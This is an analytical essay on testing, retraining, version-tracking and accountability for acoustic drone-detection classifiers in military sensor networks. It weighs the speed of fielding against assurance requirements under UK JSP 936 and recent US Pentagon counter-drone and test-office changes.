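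Goodman and colleagues experimented with pictures of handwritten digits, not ships or aircraft. A network trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees labelled all the test digits correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. They then trained a group of networks on rotations of up to 20 degrees and turned the incoming digits progressively further. When the angle changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference. When it changed slowly, networks that retrained and quickly replaced their old data stayed accurate well beyond the original range. The published step sizes overlap (10 degrees for quick change, 5 to 20 for slow), so it is hard to tell how slow the change has to be for retraining to help.

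The monitor's confidence fell along with accuracy, which supports using confidence as a warning sign of this kind of gradual change. The framework includes a check for forgetting, but the paper reports no accuracy on the original angles after retraining, so the experiment does not show that the check prevents forgetting.

### Nodes with different versions

Large networks rarely run a single version. According to UNITED24 Media, NATO has committed funding for 15,000 third-generation Sky Fortress sensors, which will supplement those already in place. Even among identical devices, some will miss an update because jamming, dead batteries or fighting puts them out of reach.

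The fusion node must be able to identify which model version produced each report. Suppose an update cuts the hypothetical node's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% and leaves its detection rate at 90%. On a quiet night, two independent alarms from updated nodes give an 89% probability of a drone, while two from old nodes give 24%. If the fusion node applied the new rates to the old nodes, it would calculate 89% for their alarms too.

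The class lists may differ too. If the new version adds the class "ground robot", a node running the old version may still report a robot as a motorcycle, and the fusion node should not count that as evidence against a robot. If a node has stopped responding, the network should assume it is running the last version it confirmed, even if someone has since sent an update.

Old versions can expose a mistake that the new model introduced, but they multiply the testing. The 12 types of node in the previous section gave 364 possible groups of three neighbours. If each type had three versions in use, there would be 8,436. An army could limit this by allowing only the current version and the one before it, and using nodes with older versions only to cue other sensors until a crew can reach them.

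### Tracing a wrong report

If a false report leads to a shooting, investigators need to find the exact model that produced it and run it again on the same sound. They can do so only if the network has kept the following records:

- **In each report:** the node's identity, the time, the model version and the threshold in force.
- **On the node:** the raw recording and a log of installations, restarts and failed updates.
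- **In a central register:** the exact model file, its training and test data, its test results, and who approved it.
- **At the fusion node:** the reports behind each track and the error rates it used to combine them.

A short version number adds only a few bytes to a report, and storing recordings on the node need not be difficult either. A hundred ten-second clips a day take up about 32 megabytes, so a 32-gigabyte card could hold nearly three years of them. The node should encrypt the recordings in case an enemy captures it. It should also keep recordings that raised no alarm, because investigators will need them to explain why the system missed a drone.

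The British Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, published in 2026 to help teams apply JSP 936, covers part of this. Whittaker reports in *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary, that the handbook treats assurance as a cycle with continuing review. It provides templates for model cards, which are short documents that teams keep up to date on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. Data cards and system cards add the wider context, and the system card is meant to be a "single source of truth" about risks and environment.

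These cards would help an investigator understand a model version, but establishing which version a particular node was running at a given time would also require the logs. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1*, organisations should adapt their existing governance rather than duplicate it, so an army could add model versions to the records it already keeps for each piece of equipment.

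An American defence checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, includes whether buyer and vendor have budgeted for continuous monitoring, retraining and updates to these cards, and whether they have agreed who is accountable if a supplied system fails. They should settle both points in the original contract, since a buyer has less leverage once thousands of nodes depend on one supplier.

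### How quickly forces retrain

Davis (2024), a US Army colonel, gives the most specific account of wartime retraining in *Mobility Matters*. Davis writes that Russian forces altered their munitions to make them sound different, which reduced the Ukrainian acoustic system's accuracy by 3%. After the system had detected the new sound a few times, its developers retrained the model and restored its performance.

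This is good evidence that retraining happened, but weak evidence of how well it worked. Davis doesn't say when the retraining took place or how long it took. The 3% could also understate the problem, because if one event in ten was an altered munition, a fall of three percentage points in accuracy could mean that the system missed 30% of them. The article also reports a false positive rate of zero without giving the number of events, and it treats Zvook and Sky Fortress as one system, although NSATU lists them separately.

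Ukraine has made training data easier to obtain. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes Avengers Labs, a Defence Ministry platform where companies train models on drone footage. Defense Mirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* reports that foreign companies can use it too. The footage helps camera classifiers more than acoustic ones, but Ukraine also collects large amounts of acoustic data, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that small models on cheap chips are quick to retrain and update.

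None of these accounts gives the time from the first sighting of a new drone to a tested update on the nodes, and no such figure seems to be public. For a small acoustic model, sending the file could take minutes, and running a batch of 20 test passes could take a day. Collecting and labelling enough recordings of the new drone will probably take longest, especially if the old model misses it.

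## Should the requirements yield when forces need the sensors quickly?

If an enemy changes its drones every two months, a new model can become obsolete soon after it passes a six-week test, but an army that skips the test may send a worse model to every node it owns. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, argued for taking more of that risk in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that works badly, and operational risk is the danger to forces in the field. For a sensor, the two are hard to separate because a classifier that misses drones endangers the people who rely on it.

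### What a delay costs

Suppose the enemy has changed its drones and the old model detects only 40% of them. A retrained model will detect 85% if the retraining worked and 10% if it went wrong. Twenty drones a week pass the network, and the enemy will change them again in eight weeks. Engineers can release the new model at once or first run one of two tests, either of which would stop a bad model.

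| Release | Change in drones detected if the model is good | Change if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 72 more | 48 fewer |
| After a one-week test | 63 more | None |
| After a six-week test | 18 more | None |

Immediate release is better than the six-week test unless the model has more than a 53% chance of being bad. It is better than the one-week test only if that chance is below 16%. The six-week test is therefore hard to defend here, and whether to skip the one-week test depends on how often retraining produces a bad model.

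Early fielding also provides evidence that a test range cannot. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, warns that enemies and field conditions can undermine assurance arguments built on testing alone. Engineers may learn more about a microphone from a few weeks near the front than from another month on a quiet range.

Even a poor warning can be better than none. Suppose a village without a siren waits 12 weeks for a fully tested one. At 100 events a day, with one in 1,000 a drone, about eight drones pass in that time. The hypothetical node, with its 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, would have warned of seven or eight of them and raised about 420 false alarms. The villagers in the earlier example judged a miss to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. By that judgment, the warnings outweigh the false alarms, and the villagers should take the siren now.

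### What an untested sensor costs

The villagers' decision depends on how often the node raises false alarms and how often it misses drones, and nobody knows either rate until someone measures it. If the false alarm rate is 10%, only 0.9% of alarms are correct, which is below the villagers' 1% threshold, so the siren does more harm than good. The break-even false alarm rate is about 9%, or about 6% if the node detects only 60% of drones.

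Urgency is a poor reason to skip four days of testing. In three days, one node can repeat the camera example's false alarm test, which was enough to support a rate below 8%. Three calm days would provide no evidence about false alarms in a storm, however. A day of test flights would give a rough detection rate.

False alarms do more harm when they trigger a launch. If a base with 20 interceptors fired one at every alarm from this node on quiet nights, it would have a 70% chance of using all 20 on false alarms.

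When bases share a model, a gap in it affects all of them at once. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious gap. If 20 bases use independently developed models, on average one base will have a gap. If all 20 use the same model, there is a 1 in 20 chance that every base has the gap; otherwise none does. The average number of affected bases is the same, but a shared gap is more dangerous because neighbouring bases can't cover for one another.

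### Is it better than what it replaces?

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 lets a team argue that an AI component adds no more risk than the system or person it replaces. This is a reasonable standard, since people would die if classifiers had to be perfect while tired sentries were accepted, but it is easy to apply badly.

Suppose sentries miss 10% of drones of every type. A classifier also misses 10% overall, but it misses 2% of a familiar type, which accounts for nine drones in ten, and 82% of a newer type, which accounts for the rest. In a raid by 20 drones of the newer type, the sentries would miss about two and the classifier about 16. An enemy who discovered this would send only the newer type.

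An average also does not show which mistakes do the most harm. Firing at a bird and firing at a friendly helicopter each count as one false engagement. The Patriot batteries in Iraq fired on friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 sorties, so a comparison over a few hundred flights would probably have recorded no such error.

A fair comparison needs figures for the sentries as well as the classifier, preferably from the same drones on the same nights. The figures should include false reports, the time from first sound to warning, and misses by drone type, distance and weather. They should also break down misses by hour, because attention fades during a shift. Sentries' logs omit drones that passed unheard, so the count of misses has to come from test flights or radar tracks. Sentries may also do better than usual when they know that inspectors are counting.

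The comparison also needs a large enough sample. If the nodes detect 90 of 100 drones and the sentries detect 85 of another 100, the nodes' true detection rate could be anywhere from 14 percentage points higher than the sentries' to 4 points lower.

Public accounts of acoustic networks rarely include a baseline for performance without the sensors. General Hecker said that gun crews shot down 80 of 84 drones, but he gave no comparable figure for the same crews before they had the sensors. Tower 22 shows that human watch teams can fail badly, but one night is not enough to estimate their error rate.

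It also matters whether the sensor replaces the sentries or supplements them. A sensor that supplements them can add detections as long as its false alarms do not distract them. If the army then withdraws the sentries to save money, it loses whatever they alone would have heard, and the comparison must be redone without them.

### Britain has too few people to apply its rules

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the senior officers responsible for AI in each defence organisation report that clear rules, such as those in JSP 936, speed up adoption because teams and suppliers know what evidence to produce. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) similarly attributes slow adoption in the United States partly to uncertainty about testing, assurance and requirements. Neither document reports a measurement of time saved, and the British officers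 were assessing their own programme.

They call the work "formative", however, and the biggest problem they report across all their statements is a shortage of suitably qualified people. The task of turning the policy into guidance for particular uses is also unfinished. They warn that without proper assurance, forces may use systems too soon, while they are still unsafe, or too late.

*AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936* (2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, reviews the directive's requirements and identifies eight areas of practical difficulty. One is deciding whether evidence and argument are adequate, which JSP 936 leaves to each risk owner. PulseAugur's machine-written summary of the paper, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, also lists ethics and human interaction with AI. It says the paper concludes that the basic framework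 is sound but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability. The paper interprets the directive's text, so it is evidence of gaps in the rules but not of how long they delay a real project.

Outside assessors cannot quickly make up the shortage. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, by the research centres CETaS (Alan Turing Institute) and CSEP (Imperial College London), identifies obstacles to both the supply of and demand for assurance services. A ministry without expert staff may also struggle to judge an assessor's work.

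Meanwhile, buying has become much faster. Since April 2026 Britain has routed software and AI through a three-month fast-track process, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). Contracts worth more than 20 million pounds previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. The two figures may not cover similar purchases, but the time saved comes from awarding contracts sooner, not from testing classifiers less. Faster awards will also send more products to the same few assessors.

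### The United States has sped up approvals and cut its testing office

Hegseth's counter-drone memo, dated 28 September 2026 and reissued on 5 November, mostly concerns approval procedures. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a repost of the department's summary, every obstacle to approval must have an owner and a timeline. Officials must send their reasons for any refusal to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office. The November changes that Vincent describes affect which lawyers handle reviews, not what evidence a system needs.

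Many of these measures do not reduce the evidence about a classifier. For example, a faster radio licence or legal review does not affect how well a microphone detects drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo also promises quicker permission to connect software to military networks, but only for "tested, validated systems".

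Once a weapon has passed a safety review, the services may not review it again for the same set-up and purpose unless an important change has made it riskier. This rule saves time with conventional guns, but it could weaken the evidence for a classifier, which can behave differently after engineers retrain it or after it moves from a desert base to a snowy one, even if the device itself is unchanged. The rule is safe only if officials treat both retraining and a move to a different environment as important changes.

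The memo also requires officials to document a refusal or delay, but neither Vincent's articles nor the department's summary mentions a similar requirement for approvals that turn out badly. This gives an unsure official a reason to approve. The summary does state that the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members.

At the same time, fewer people are available to examine the evidence. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees weapons testing independently of the armed services. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included test failures of the Sergeant York air defence gun, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026)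 by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the office performed redundant functions that slowed delivery, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

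GAO found some support for both views. The changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Military Times adds that the office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route, and that it lost its directorate for emerging technologies. Much of the evidence of harm comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in reversing the cuts, and GAO did not confirm any case of a hidden fault reaching troops. Still, the Pentagon's test manual for AI is of little use without independent testers to carry it out.

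### Ways to move faster without giving up the tests

One compromise is to base the required evidence on what a classifier's output can trigger. CSIS recommends publishing minimum evidence for each of JSP 936's five risk levels. The village siren might then need only its four days of testing, while a gun that fires without further checks would need tens of thousands of harmless events without a false alarm. But a node rated low-risk can later be connected to a gun, and a rating that suits one node may not suit 14,000 that share its flaws. The rating should therefore apply to each connection and to the network as a whole.

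Another is provisional fielding. Hegseth's memo allows interim, conditional or time-bound approvals where testing supports an assessment of low or manageable risk, so some testing still comes first. For the village, an approval might cover sirens in one district for eight weeks, with 20 test flights every fortnight and a named officer who can withdraw the model. CSIS wants contracts to fund monitoring and to specify in advance what would prompt retraining. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) likewise argues that assurance has to cover monitoring and changing conditions, not only accuracy in a fixed test.

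Without the test flights, provisional fielding would give little protection, because ordinary monitoring rarely reveals missed drones. Its end date would also be hard to enforce, because no commander will want to switch off the only siren in wartime. When the approval expires, the permitted uses of the classifier's output could instead be reduced, for example by no longer using it to direct gun crews but leaving the siren on.

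CSIS also proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operational domain. This would suit a network whose models change every few weeks, as long as each update still has to pass the old tests that check whether the model has forgotten any classes. A computer can run these tests overnight on stored recordings.

Sharing test ranges and recordings compromises the requirements least, because it makes testing itself faster. Task Force 401 is to keep a common store of technical data and hazard assessments. Britain's AI Model Arena, which CSIS wants to make permanent, tests models in realistic missions and against hostile inputs. With shared recordings, suppliers would not each have to fly the same drones, and buyers could compare suppliers' models on the same events. But if every supplier also trains on those recordings, their models may develop the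 same gaps, so the range should keep some recordings secret from suppliers.

In a separate report on test policy, GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' views throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. In its August 2026 letter opposing the testing cuts, Senator Warren's office wrote that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

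### Evidence that would decide between them

The table of release dates depends on how often retraining produces a bad model and how soon anyone notices one in the field. Armies could measure both, the first by recording every update that a test rejects. If engineers notice a bad model within a week and restore the old one, releasing it immediately loses six detections instead of 48. The chance of a bad model must then be above 60%, rather than 16%, for the one-week test to beat immediate release.

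Some public evidence on what tests find has become harder to obtain. DOT&E's annual reports described problems that testers had found in major weapons, but the office has removed all of those reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

After a new drone is first sighted, armies should also record how long it takes to get the first usable recordings, train the model, test it, approve it and install it. If testing takes two days out of 60, cutting it would save little time, and armies should instead try to collect recordings or approve models faster.

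An army could run a direct trial on warning networks by randomly choosing which districts get a new model after a short test and which wait for the full test, then flying the same test drones through both groups. For a gun, no trial of that size would detect an error as rare as the Patriot's, so the argument for keeping the full requirements there is the harm that one mistake can do.
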